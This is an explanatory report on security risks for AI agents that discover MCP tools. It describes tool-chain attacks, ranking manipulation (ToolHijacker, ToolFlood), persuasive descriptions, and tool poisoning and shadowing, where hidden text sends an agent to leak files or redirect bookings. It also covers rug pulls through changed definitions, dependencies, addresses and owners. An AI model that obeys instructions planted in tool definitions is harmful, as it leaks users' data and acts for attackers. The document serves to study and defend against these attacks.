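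Arcade's experiment had a similar problem on a smaller scale. The first search returned every required tool in 93% of the Codex runs, no doubt helped by the small pool of 100 tools. Partee and colleagues attribute only one of the 24 missed calls to the search system. They blame most of the others on how the agent divided up the task, because it never asked for the tool it needed.

An operator with a few hundred tools can avoid the problem by loading every tool definition. The definitions in AppWorld take up about 65,000 tokens and those in MCP-Bench about 59,000, and either set fits in a modern context window. Each request costs more, but no tool is left out.

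### More tools that act on the world

Agents can find far more tools than they could two years ago, and many of these tools do more than look things up. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. Only about 4,900 of them existed in January 2025. Stein had a language model sort the tools into three groups: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people checked samples of 100 tools each and agreed with 81% of the labels.

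Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use going to action tools rose from 27% to 65%, measured by downloads rather than calls. Stein matched 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools, to monthly download counts from the package stores npm and PyPI, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If an email server has one tool for reading messages and three for sending, moving and deleting them, each download adds one use of a perception tool and three uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads messages.

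The counts also leave out remote servers, and they can include the same developer many times because a coding agent on a new virtual machine may download its servers again. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The data are good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can act, but they don't show that actions make up 65% of what agents do. Action tools make up 36% of published tools when the tools aren't weighted by downloads.

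Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. These are hard to assess in advance, because the same tool can look up a timetable or make a purchase. Narrower tools are also moving into riskier areas. Stein counted 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Agents also increasingly help write the tools. In February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs of AI assistance, up from 6% in January 2025.

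The host application determines whether a person sees an action before it happens. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications with public code on GitHub. Only 37% wait for approval before running a tool. In the others, the model can call any tool that is switched on.

### Harmless tools that are dangerous together

Some risks arise only when tools are combined, so approving each tool separately does not catch them. For example, an agent might have separate browser tools for opening web pages, clicking on things and uploading files. Each has an ordinary use, but an agent with all three could open an attacker's page, click the upload button there and send the attacker a private file from the user's disk.

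In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced this sequence in an isolated test environment and reported it to the maker of a widely used browser server. The maker first considered the problem outside its security scope, but about two weeks later changed how the server handles file uploads.

Researchers found the browser case through an automated search for flaws in 10,121 public servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. Their software extracts the code behind each tool, and a language model identifies where untrusted data could enter and where it could do damage. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model checks whether the first could produce something the second relies on, such as a file. The software then links pairs into chains of up to four tools, discards implausible chains, and uses the model to generate a concrete attack.

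This produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains of tools. Zha and colleagues tested 150 reports by hand, from a sample of 100 servers, and confirmed 124 (105 of the 130 about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains). When they ran the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains without the earlier steps, the harmful effect never occurred, so the danger in these cases came from the combination of tools.

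The 31% figure is a share of reports, most of them unconfirmed, and doesn't measure how common such flaws are. Chains made up only 13% of the reports in the hand-checked sample, and the 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers. Server size may explain part of the difference between the two percentages. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of the chain reports in the full collection but none of those in the sample, so the method's accuracy is least certain where tools can combine in the most ways.

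Zha and colleagues looked only for chains of tools within a single server. An agent that discovers tools at run time can combine a browser from one supplier with an upload tool from another, and neither supplier could spot the danger of the combination by examining its own code.

Checking every combination in advance quickly becomes laborious as the number of tools grows. Among n tools there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so ten tools form 90 pairs and an eleventh adds 20 more. Arcade's 8,200 tools form about 67 million. Zha and colleagues needed 0.44 seconds per pair on their equipment, and at that speed checking all of Arcade's pairs would take almost a year, not counting longer chains. More computers would shorten this. After a change to one tool, only the pairs that include it need another check, which would take about two hours. But the method needs the code behind every tool, and the supplier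 of a remote server doesn't have to publish it.

A safety review of a fixed set of tools doesn't cover tools that an agent may add later. Suppose a reviewer approves an agent because it can open web pages and click on things but can't reach the user's files. If the agent later finds and adds an upload tool, that reasoning no longer holds, even if the original tools are unchanged and the upload tool has passed its own review. For an agent that discovers its tools, the reviewer has to consider every tool the agent could find, or the operator has to restrict what it can find.

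## How can an attacker get an agent to choose a harmful tool?

An attacker can get an agent to choose a harmful tool by tailoring the tool's name and description, because the supplier writes that text and the agent uses it to choose. The tool also has to be listed in a catalogue and appear in the agent's search results, and the model has to choose it over rival tools. An attacker can also put instructions to the model inside a tool's definition, which can work even if the agent never calls the tool. In experiments on models from 2024 and 2025, these attacks often succeeded more than half the time. It is less clear how often attackers use them in practice. One scan found no overt case in 14,353 public servers, while an earlier study reported poisoned definitions in about 5%.

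### Getting into the catalogue

An attacker can publish a harmful server under a name that looks like a trusted one. If a railway's server is called "northrail-tickets" and the attacker's is called "northrail-ticket", a user who leaves off the last letter installs the attacker's program. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and identified four routes by which a harmful server could reach users. Look-alike names were the most common, at 34%. The instructions in 73% of the guides were to run a program straight from a GitHub address without checking whether anyone had altered it. The survey shows where users are exposed, but it doesn't count actual attacks.

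An agent that searches a catalogue may have only the tools' text to tell a harmful tool from a legitimate one. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes harmful tools that copy a legitimate tool's name exactly and present the original as outdated. A model that encounters both tools for the first time has little reason to question that claim, though a user who has bought tickets through a railway's tool for a year might find it odd.

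Registries could screen out such entries, but many don't. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes a 2026 test in which the company, which sells security software, submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 registries. Nine accepted it. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* says that those nine did not review it and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. The company doesn't explain what happened at the eleventh registry. The test shows that it is easy to get a malicious server listed, but it doesn't show whether an agent would choose that server.

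OX Security reports no reply from a registry operator. Anthropic did reply, but about a different finding, which concerns how a host starts a local server. The host runs whatever command its configuration contains, even if the command doesn't start a working MCP server. Anthropic called this "expected" and declined to change it. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that promotes its author's security product, quotes Anthropic as saying "this design does represent a secure default". The post adds that Anthropic rejected four proposals from OX Security, including one to make marketplaces require signed paperwork from verified developers.

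This design makes look-alike servers more dangerous. A harmful local server can do damage as soon as the host launches it, before the model has chosen any tool.

The official MCP registry checks that publishers control the account or domain in a server's name, but one of its ownership checks had a gap. According to *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the registry confirmed who owned a container package by looking for a matching label inside it. If the package store refused the lookup because it had received too many requests, the registry accepted the entry anyway. Any logged-in publisher could therefore use their own name to list packages that belonged to somebody else. The flaw affected versions of the registry software before 1.7.9.

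### Ranking high in a tool search

In the earlier retrieval example, the timetable tool's supplier could raise the tool's score from 0.80 to 1.00, above the real ticket tool's, just by rewriting its description to match the query vector, (0.8, 0.6). The tool still couldn't sell a ticket, but it could collect the traveller's details and return an invented confirmation number.

Attackers don't normally know the exact query, so they have to write for many possible ones. Another user might ask to "pay for a seat to Leeds", which could have the vector (0.6, 0.8). A description halfway between the two queries has the vector (0.71, 0.71) and scores about 0.99 for each:

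0.8 × 0.71 + 0.6 × 0.71 ≈ 0.99

The legitimate ticket tool scores 0.96 for the first query and 1.00 for the second. The attacker's tool doesn't always rank first, but if the search returns two tools, it appears in the results for both queries.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that automates this approach. The paper assumes that the attacker can't see the users' requests, the other tools, the search software or the model, and can't send test queries. The attacker therefore practises on an imitation of the system, using invented requests and tools and their own search software and language model.

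The description has two parts. The first resembles the invented requests as closely as possible, so that the search returns the tool. The second gets the practice model to choose the tool from the results. The attacker then publishes the description and relies on the real system responding in much the same way. This is a reasonable assumption for the search stage, because different embedding models tend to learn similar patterns.

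Shi and colleagues tested the attack on eight language models and four search programs. On the benchmark MetaTool, the harmful tool appeared in the search results every time. With Llama-3.3-70B as the practice model, GPT-4o chose the harmful tool in 96% of trials, even though the two models have different designs. A filter that looks for unnatural text missed 86% of the descriptions that a language model had written for the attack, presumably because they read like ordinary prose.

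An attacker with several tools can keep legitimate tools out of the search results. For the query (0.8, 0.6), two harmful tools scoring above the real ticket tool's 0.96 would fill both places in the results, and the model would never see the real one. *ToolFlood* (2026) develops an attack of this kind. It notes that ToolHijacker must still compete with legitimate tools in the results, and that its success can fall when the target model differs from the practice model. Crowding legitimate tools out of the search works the same way whichever language model the agent uses.

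A better model is therefore only a partial defence. It might reject all the results and search again, but it can't choose a tool that the search never returns. The attack requires several entries in the same catalogue, which are easy to add to a registry that accepts submissions without review, but much harder to add to a small selection like Docker's, where the owner builds the servers.

### Winning the model's preference

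Once a harmful tool is among the model's options, its name or description can determine whether the model chooses it. In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave agents six servers that did the same job, one of which had a manipulated name or description. They tested eight kinds of server, including weather, web search and cryptocurrency prices, with ten queries for each kind and five language models.

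The researchers' most effective method was adding one sentence of extravagant praise to a tool's description. The models then chose that tool 100% of the time in almost every setting. Putting praise in the tool's name usually worked too, although in a few cases GPT-4o chose the praised tool less often than it would have by chance.

A human reviewer would probably notice such a sentence, so Wang and colleagues also tried subtler wording. They had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions in four advertising styles: supposed expert advice, emotional appeal, exaggeration, and suggestion. The software then revised each text over several rounds and kept the versions that looked least suspicious.

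| Model | Chose the tool when its description posed as expert advice | Average for all four styles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95% | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 22% |

Random choice among six servers would select the manipulated tool 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues assumed this baseline rather than measuring it, which is a weakness because models often pick the first of several near-identical tools. The ten queries also weren't really separate tests, since in 93 of the 160 combinations of model, style and server, the model chose the manipulated tool either every time or never. Each average is therefore based on something closer to 32 independent trials, one per description, than to 320, and GPT-4o's 22% may not differ from chance.

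The wording mattered to the other models, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the tool in 95% of trials when its description was presented as expert advice, but in only 29% when the description was exaggerated. A fixed position in the list wouldn't explain that difference.

The descriptions that worked best were also hard to detect. Five language models acting as reviewers flagged 37.5% of the crudely flattering descriptions and 10% of the original, honest ones as suspicious, but only 0% to 5% of the revised advertisements, and none of those that posed as expert advice. A registry that relied on this kind of review would have rejected honest tools at a higher rate than tools with revised advertisements.

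A supplier may write this way to win business rather than to steal data. Wang and colleagues considered a paid server that takes business from its competitors, and estimated that manipulation could divert more than $200,000 a year among web search servers alone. This estimate is rough at best because it depends on guesses, such as that 1% of users pay and make ten calls a day. The attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing, such as following Anthropic's advice to put common search words in a description.

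Manipulation may be less effective when an attacker's competitors use it too. A further test used eight servers that tell the time, six with manipulated text and two without. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one of the two unmanipulated servers every time. Their explanations cited a preference for the most straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose manipulated servers. The test covered only one kind of server.

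Newer models have replaced all five, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent would do. But the experiments show that a supplier can change which tool a model chooses without changing what its tool does.

### Instructions hidden in a definition

Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model inside a tool's definition. According to Guo and colleagues, the security company Invariant Labs disclosed the problem in April 2025. The attack works because a model can't reliably distinguish a description of a tool from an instruction it should follow. For example, a weather tool's description might include an instruction to read a private file and send its contents with the forecast request. The user would still get a correct forecast and wouldn't notice the leak.

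Users rarely see a tool's full definition, and an attacker can put the instruction outside the main description. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that each input field can have its own description, which the model also reads and the protocol doesn't check. A reviewer who reads only a weather tool's main description would miss an instruction in the city field's description.

A poisoned definition can also change how the agent uses other tools. Suppose the railway's booking tool requires the traveller's email address. The weather tool's description could include a false rule that all train bookings must use a particular address, which belongs to the attacker. The agent would then call the railway's genuine tool and have the ticket sent to the attacker. The railway would record an ordinary booking, and the weather server would record nothing, because the agent never called it. Guo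 and colleagues call this a shadowing attack. *ToolTweak* (2025) credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with showing that one server's descriptions can influence other tools and lead the agent to leak private messages and other secrets.

MCP's separation between servers offers no protection here, because the weather server never contacts the railway's server or reads its data. The host puts the two texts together only in the model's context window.

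Tool search offers some protection as a side effect. If the host loads every tool definition at the start, a poisoned one can influence every task. With search, the text of a poisoned weather tool stays out of a train booking unless the search returns that tool. The attacker would then also have to write a description that ranks well for train bookings, which ToolHijacker suggests is feasible.

An attack's success also depends on what the agent is allowed to do without asking the user. Guo and colleagues described 31 types of attack and built working versions of many of them. They found that agents could carry out file operations without the user's confirmation but typically needed explicit approval to run malicious code, so attacks that read or changed files were more likely to succeed.

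Maloyan and Namiot measured how much one harmful server can affect an agent that uses several. They ran 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. They wrote 137 of the scenarios, but most came from two existing test collections. The study tests the weakness that makes poisoning possible, which is that models follow instructions in text they should only read. It doesn't measure which tool an agent chooses, because the attacks placed instructions in documents, tool results and requests from servers.

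| Attack | Tools called directly | Tools called through MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a document | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Instructions in a tool's result | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| One server influencing the use of another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| All scenarios | 26.4% | 52.8% |

Attacks by a single harmful server succeeded more often when the agent had more servers, rising from 47.8% of cases when the harmful server was the only one connected to 78.3% when it was one of five. This matters for dynamic discovery because an agent that adds servers as it works gives a harmful one more tools to influence. Telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

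Maloyan and Namiot attribute the doubling of the overall rate to MCP's design, which doesn't require the host to mark which server a piece of text came from. This is debatable because the tools and the injected text were the same with and without MCP, so the difference presumably comes from how the software presented the text to the model, which each host decides for itself. Their paper already answers this objection by arguing that a protocol shouldn't leave that choice to hosts. They found that none of the three hosts they examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) marked text that servers had asked the model to process. The study used the first version of the protocol, from late 2024, and its three models are now old, so current rates could be very different.

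### How common is tool poisoning?

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry in August 2026 and found no tool poisoning. A count of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate of detectable cases can plausibly be. By the method Kraishan used, the upper end of the 95% interval for zero cases among n servers is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96:

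3.84 / (14,353 + 3.84) ≈ 0.00027, or 0.027%

An earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers (Hasan et al., 2025) reported poisoning in about 5% of them. At that rate, Kraishan would have found more than 700 poisoned servers. The two studies may well have counted different things.

Different definitions of poisoning could explain part of the gap. Kraishan's scanner looked for overt cases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, hide actions from the user or read password files. A broader definition might include any order addressed to the model, even an honest developer's "always check the timetable before booking".

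False alarms could account for more of it. Kraishan checked samples of the scanner's other findings by hand, and only 17% of its alarms about command injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on a server, were correct. Correcting for the false alarms reduced the estimated rate of command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%. If a poisoning detector were equally accurate, the same correction would reduce a reported rate of 5% to less than 1%. Kraishan warns that differences between published rates for MCP flaws may reflect differences in detectors as much as in servers, and cites as an example another figure from Hasan and colleagues, the 7.2% rate for general vulnerabilities.

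Kraishan's scanner could also have missed cases, because it could detect only the kinds of wording listed beforehand. An attacker could evade it by paraphrasing the instruction, writing it in another language or encoding it. The persuasive descriptions in Wang and colleagues' experiment contain no orders, so a scan for orders can't measure how common such descriptions are. The limit of 0.027% allows for chance but not for cases the scanner missed.

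The scanner looked for poisoning in tool definitions extracted from the code, but it could extract these from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. If each of those repositories counts as one server, the upper limit rises to about 0.09%. Kraishan's patterns also skip docstrings, the explanatory text inside Python functions, to avoid false alarms, but Guo and colleagues put test attacks there. If this rule also applied to the poisoning patterns, the scanner could have missed even crude cases.

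The two studies also covered different servers. Kraishan examined the official registry, whose maintainers can remove malicious entries, but not the independent marketplaces, where OX Security found it easy to place a test entry. Kraishan also had no code for about a third of the servers in the official registry. Shen and colleagues mention community reports of poisoned descriptions in two other registries, Smithery and Glama. Published code isn't conclusive for a remote server, because the supplier can send clients a description that differs from the published one, or change it after approval.

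Kraishan's result is good evidence that crude poisoning was rare in the official registry in August 2026, even at the higher limit of 0.09%. It is much weaker evidence about how common disguised poisoning was, and Hasan and colleagues' 5% can't settle that unless we know how many of the alarms were real. Neither figure measures how many people are at risk. About half of the servers Kraishan scanned had no stars on GitHub, a rough sign that few people use them, and one poisoned server with many users could do more harm than hundreds that nobody installs.

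## How can a tool become harmful after it was approved?

An approved tool can become harmful through a change to its definition, its server's code, the packages that code relies on, its server's address, or its owner. Users normally approve a tool by name, and the name can stay the same through all five changes. When a tool turns harmful after approval, known as a rug pull, the supplier may have planned it from the start, decided on it later, or lost control of the tool to someone else.

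Suppose a user approved the railway's "book_train" tool in January. By June, any of these could have changed without a new request for approval:

| Place of the change | What the user still sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | "book_train", on an approved server | New text that the model reads |
| Server's code | A tool that still sells tickets | What else the program does with the booking |
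| Packages beneath the code | The same server with the same version number | New releases of other people's code |
| Address | The same web address in the settings | Which machine answers, and whose program it runs |
| Owner | The same name and listing | Who can publish the next version |

### The tool definition

*Deadbugz*, a Pillar Security report (Fogel, 2026), describes an MCP server that turns harmful after three tool calls. Somebody offered the server, "productivity-suite", to software projects in August 2026. It has one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it. The server counts each client's tool calls and at first returns ordinary definitions. After the third call, it returns different text under the same tool names. The new text directs the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and command history on the user's machine, and to hide this from the user.

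A reviewer who reads both definitions and tries each tool once would find nothing wrong. MCP's rule against changing the tool list as a side effect of a call doesn't stop a malicious server. The server in this example declares support for notices of changed tools, so compatible clients can pick up the new text.

One GitHub account proposed the server to unrelated projects in 23 pull requests (suggested changes to a project's files), all submitted within 74 minutes. When Fogel reviewed the requests, 19 were closed, four were open, and no project had merged any. The campaign is good evidence that attackers have begun to use delayed definitions, but it doesn't show that it harmed anyone. The attacker had also published the server's code with the three-call trigger in it, which a more careful attacker wouldn't do.

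Fogel cites an earlier demonstration, from April 2025, in which Invariant Labs offered a harmless tool and later changed its description. The new description caused a trusted WhatsApp server to send the user's chat history to an attacker.

Whether a user could notice such a change depends partly on the host application. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. They distinguish a simple display, which shows only a server's name, connection status and on-off switch, from a complete one, which also lists each tool's description. Users can't see a reworded definition in the simple display. In the complete display, they would have to look again and remember the old wording to notice the change.

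An ordinary restart can bring in changed tool definitions, because hosts fetch the latest versions when they restart their clients. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) notes that software updates can do the same, and offers a program that compares a server's definitions with the ones the user first accepted.

Removing a tool from the list doesn't always stop an agent from using it. Li and Gao found that a model could request a tool that no longer existed but still appeared in the conversation history, and that the host would pass the call on without checking.

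### The server's code

The best-known MCP rug pull took one line of code. Postmark, which businesses use to send email, publishes an MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025, a software engineer in Paris uploaded a near-identical copy to the package store npm as "postmark-mcp". Postmark said the package was not its own, according to The Stack.

Koi, the security company that exposed the package, counted 15 versions that worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 then added a line of code that blind-copied every email to an address at a web domain that seemed to be another of the developer's projects. The copies contained the whole message, which could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. The intended recipients couldn't see the extra address, and the agent received the usual confirmation that it had sent the email.

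Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version because it behaved differently from earlier ones, and the company's researchers then found the line. They asked the developer for an explanation. The developer didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new downloads, but copies that people had already installed kept forwarding mail. Koi advised users to uninstall the package and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

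Koi's account of the damage is less reliable than its account of the code. Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate "for months" and puts downloads at 1,500 a week. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and that it had 1,643 downloads in total. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, dates the harmful version to 17 September. If both dates are right, the package was clean on npm for about two days, and many users may never have had a clean version.

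Koi also guessed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, and counted these as 300 organisations. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, that gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But one company can download a package several times, so the number of organisations may be lower. Koi sells a product that blocks packages like this one, so it benefits from a high estimate. Nobody seems to know how many people the package affected.

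The case still shows that the usual signs of trust offer little protection. The developer used a real name, had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects and maintained 31 other packages. Users whose settings fetched the newest version at each launch would have received the extra line automatically. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have prevented this, but only until the user switched to a newer version, so the security firm Bishop Fox recommends a new review before each update.

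The harmful agent skills that researchers at the security company Zenity reported in August 2026 were also difficult to clean up. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that a user installs into an agent. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but people who had already installed them still had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

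With a remote server, the user has no copy of the code to pin. OX Security points out in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article it contributed to the news site The Hacker News, that the supplier may publish code on GitHub and run something else. Reading the published code can still expose a careless attacker, but it can't show what happens to a booking request after it leaves the user's machine.

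### The packages beneath the server

An MCP server may contain only a few hundred lines of its author's code. For everything else, such as encryption or web requests, it relies on packages that other people wrote, which in turn rely on others. An attacker who takes over one of these packages can reach every server that depends on it. Google reports that most of the highest-impact supply chain attacks it tracked in 2025 and early 2026 involved code repositories, software dependencies or developer tools.

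In June 2026, a wave of attacks by the Shai-Hulud family of worms reached PyPI, the Python package store. A worm is a program that spreads itself, and these did so partly by stealing the credentials developers use to publish packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* identified 23 new malicious releases. These releases searched developers' machines for cloud credentials, publishing credentials and the settings of AI coding tools. Nine of the 23 had "mcp" in their names.

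Socket believes that the nine MCP-themed packages were bait for developers looking for popular tools, much like the look-alike servers that attackers place in registries. That makes them weaker evidence of a rug pull than they seem, because a user who installed "openai-mcp" by mistake had never approved a good version. But the attackers also published harmful releases of six established bioinformatics packages that researchers already trusted. A server that relied on one of the six could have installed the harmful release without any change by the server's author.

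According to SecurityWeek, the harmful releases in this wave had no matching changes on GitHub, so a reviewer who read only the public repository would have missed them. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* describes the reverse case. A listed MCP server for cryptocurrency security had a clean package on PyPI, but its linked GitHub repository contained settings that started the worm when a developer opened the project in Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. A reviewer therefore has to examine the copy that will run, and may also have to examine the other copy.

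### Why pinning a server may not pin its packages

Naming an exact version in the settings, or "pinning" it, is common advice and largely prevents anyone from silently swapping the server's own package. It may not protect the software that package depends on, as a test by the security company Corelight shows, so the claim in Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* that nobody can silently swap a pinned version is too broad.

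*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes an administrator's workstation on which AI coding assistants used several MCP servers. James Lagermann of Corelight examined the workstation and found that one server, pinned to a fixed release, had run with 15 different sets of packages over five weeks, although its version number never changed and nobody had touched its settings. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the library that handles encryption, one that handles login tokens, and the MCP development kit itself.

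The cause was that the assistants started the server with uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it from a single line in the settings. The server's developers had supplied a lock file, which recorded the exact version and hash of every package, but uvx ignored it and used the looser list of requirements in the server's package. Such a list might require "version 3 or later" of a library, which any newer release satisfies. Each time uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it looked up the requirements on PyPI again and could get different releases.

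Stricter version requirements can still let in malicious code. In npm's notation, "~1.2.3" accepts version 1.2.3 and later small fixes such as 1.2.4, but not 1.3.0. Attackers have published their code as such small fixes, according to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*.

The launcher reused finished environments, so most launches didn't trigger a rebuild. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and the launcher's store held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days. The interval between builds matters because a hijacked package may stay online for only minutes or hours before somebody removes it.

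For example, suppose an attacker controls a package for three hours, and a computer rebuilds its environment every 48 hours. If the timing is random, the chance that the computer installs the harmful release is 3/48, or about 6%. In a company with 20 such computers that rebuild independently, the chance that at least one installs it is much higher:

1 − (1 − 3/48)²⁰ ≈ 0.72

One infected computer may be enough to expose many systems. In one week, the servers on Corelight's workstation connected more than 1,600 times to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and any code in the servers' packages ran with the same access.

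Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own laboratory. For 23 of them, about two-thirds, the recommended installation fetched packages from a public store at every launch, at every installation or whenever somebody built a new image of the server. The published total doesn't separate servers that fetch packages at every launch from those that fetch them only at installation, which are less exposed because they don't change until somebody reinstalls them. The 35 servers also aren't a random sample, so the two-thirds figure is a rough indication at best.

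Corelight sells network monitoring to security teams, so it benefits when they worry about unnoticed connections. But others can easily check its finding about the launcher, and the remedy it tested doesn't require its products. Zorz doesn't mention any harmful code in the 23 changed packages. The changes were presumably ordinary updates, but an attacker could use the same channel.

### Freezing a server, and what it costs

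Corelight responded by freezing the whole installation. It pinned each of five servers to one commit, an exact saved state of its code. It installed them once from lock files with hashes, switched off their update checks, and had the assistants start the installed copies directly instead of through the launcher. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and each server's list of installed packages always matched the list from the day of installation.

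This result is convincing but not very surprising, because the method removes every step that would fetch new code. The test mainly rules out some overlooked mechanism that updates packages anyway. The method works only for servers on the user's own machine, because the supplier of a remote server decides which packages run there and the user can't freeze them.

Freezing also keeps old flaws. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of the 40 affected security. The lock file protected the server from new malicious releases but also kept out fixes that the server's authors had not yet added to the file.

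A frozen copy can miss a security fix, such as the one made to the Git server in MCP's official collection of examples. This server lets an agent work with Git, the standard system for recording changes to code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) describes a flaw in versions before 2025.9.25, in which one tool could create a code repository in any folder the server could reach. The server's other tools could then work on that folder. The developers fixed the flaw by deleting the tool, which changed the tool list and removed the tool from any agent that relied on it.

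Another repair followed about 13 months later. Users can restrict the Git server to one repository, but *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) explains that such a file inside the repository let the server get around this restriction until version 2026.10.28. A user who froze the server at the version released with the 2025 repair could have kept the second flaw for over a year.

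Somebody therefore has to keep a frozen server up to date. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night, installs any repair the next morning and records the change. A company with a security team can do this, but a single user with a dozen servers probably won't. For that user, automatic updates may well be safer, since old flaws are certain to accumulate and a hijacked release may never arrive. Corelight's test can't show which choice is safer because it measured how often packages changed, not how often either choice led to harm.

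### The address where the server runs

The program at a remote server's address can change while the address stays the same. Smithery, a registry that also hosts many of the servers it lists, had a flaw in 2025 that would have let an attacker replace thousands of programs at once. Contributors submit a server's code, and Smithery builds and runs it. The security company GitGuardian found that a submission could make the build system disclose files outside the contributor's project. One of these files held a credential for Smithery's hosting provider.

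That credential gave control of 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers, when it should have given access only to a store of finished programs. GitGuardian's researchers confirmed that they could run commands on these machines. They also recorded the traffic to one server and found a client's access key in it. An attacker could have collected such keys from thousands of users, or altered the servers' responses to insert instructions for the model. The servers' developers wouldn't have changed anything, and users would have seen the same names and addresses.

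GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June 2025, and Smithery had fully fixed it two days later. In its account, published that October, GitGuardian said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Smithery deserves credit for the quick repair, but the incident shows how much can depend on one hosting company. The damage could have lasted long after the repair, because most of the servers used long-lived keys, which an attacker can keep using until the owner replaces them.

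The content behind an approved link can change too. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a skill described as a web page builder. The skill directed the agent to a web address for its remaining instructions. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's review on GitHub and explains that AIR changed the content at that address only after the skill had passed every check. The skill's own text could stay as the reviewers had approved it.

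AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. AIR designed the skill to be harmless, and it collected only the user's email address. AIR sells protection against such skills, but the method doesn't depend on its number being right. A remote MCP server gives its supplier even more freedom to change the tool than this skill gave AIR, because the supplier hosts the entire program.

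A stranger can also take over a tool's address if nobody renews it. For the October 2026 article, OX Security collected 15,465 servers from five registries. Many shared an address, which left 5,095 distinct hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies the machine). About 117 of these (2.3%) no longer resolved, meaning the internet's directory could not translate them into a working location. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

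A stranger therefore couldn't take over most of the 117 hostnames. A hostname can stop resolving because its owner deleted one DNS entry but kept the domain. OX Security doesn't report that anybody had bought the six domains or that agents were still calling them. The company sells security software, and its article advertises a longer report and an online event, so it has a reason to exaggerate the risk, but six in 5,095 is small enough that exaggeration seems unlikely.

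If the railway let its domain lapse, though, a new owner could set up a server there and receive every request from agents that still use one of those six addresses. The requests would contain travellers' names and journeys, and possibly access keys like the one GitGuardian recorded. The new owner could answer with new tool definitions, which the host would pass to the model under the railway's name. Encryption wouldn't help, because whoever controls a domain can obtain a valid certificate for it. The official MCP registry accepts control of a domain as proof of identity, so the new owner could probably publish updates there as well.

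### The owner

Anyone who takes control of a tool from its owner can make all the other changes. They may have bought it, stolen a password or taken over an account that the original owner abandoned. Archestra, which sells software for managing MCP servers, estimates that about one server in ten depends on a single person. If that person leaves, there may be no colleague to notice what happens to the account.

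Li and Gao examined 67,057 entries in six registries to study how strangers could take over abandoned servers. Many registries store only a link to the author's GitHub account. If the author deletes or renames the account, the old name can become available for someone else to register. The new owner can then create a project with the same title, and the registry's link will lead to it. On one large registry, mcp.so, Li and Gao found 1,379 links that no longer worked and 111 accounts that could be taken over this way. The registries had not kept checking who owned an account after adding the link.

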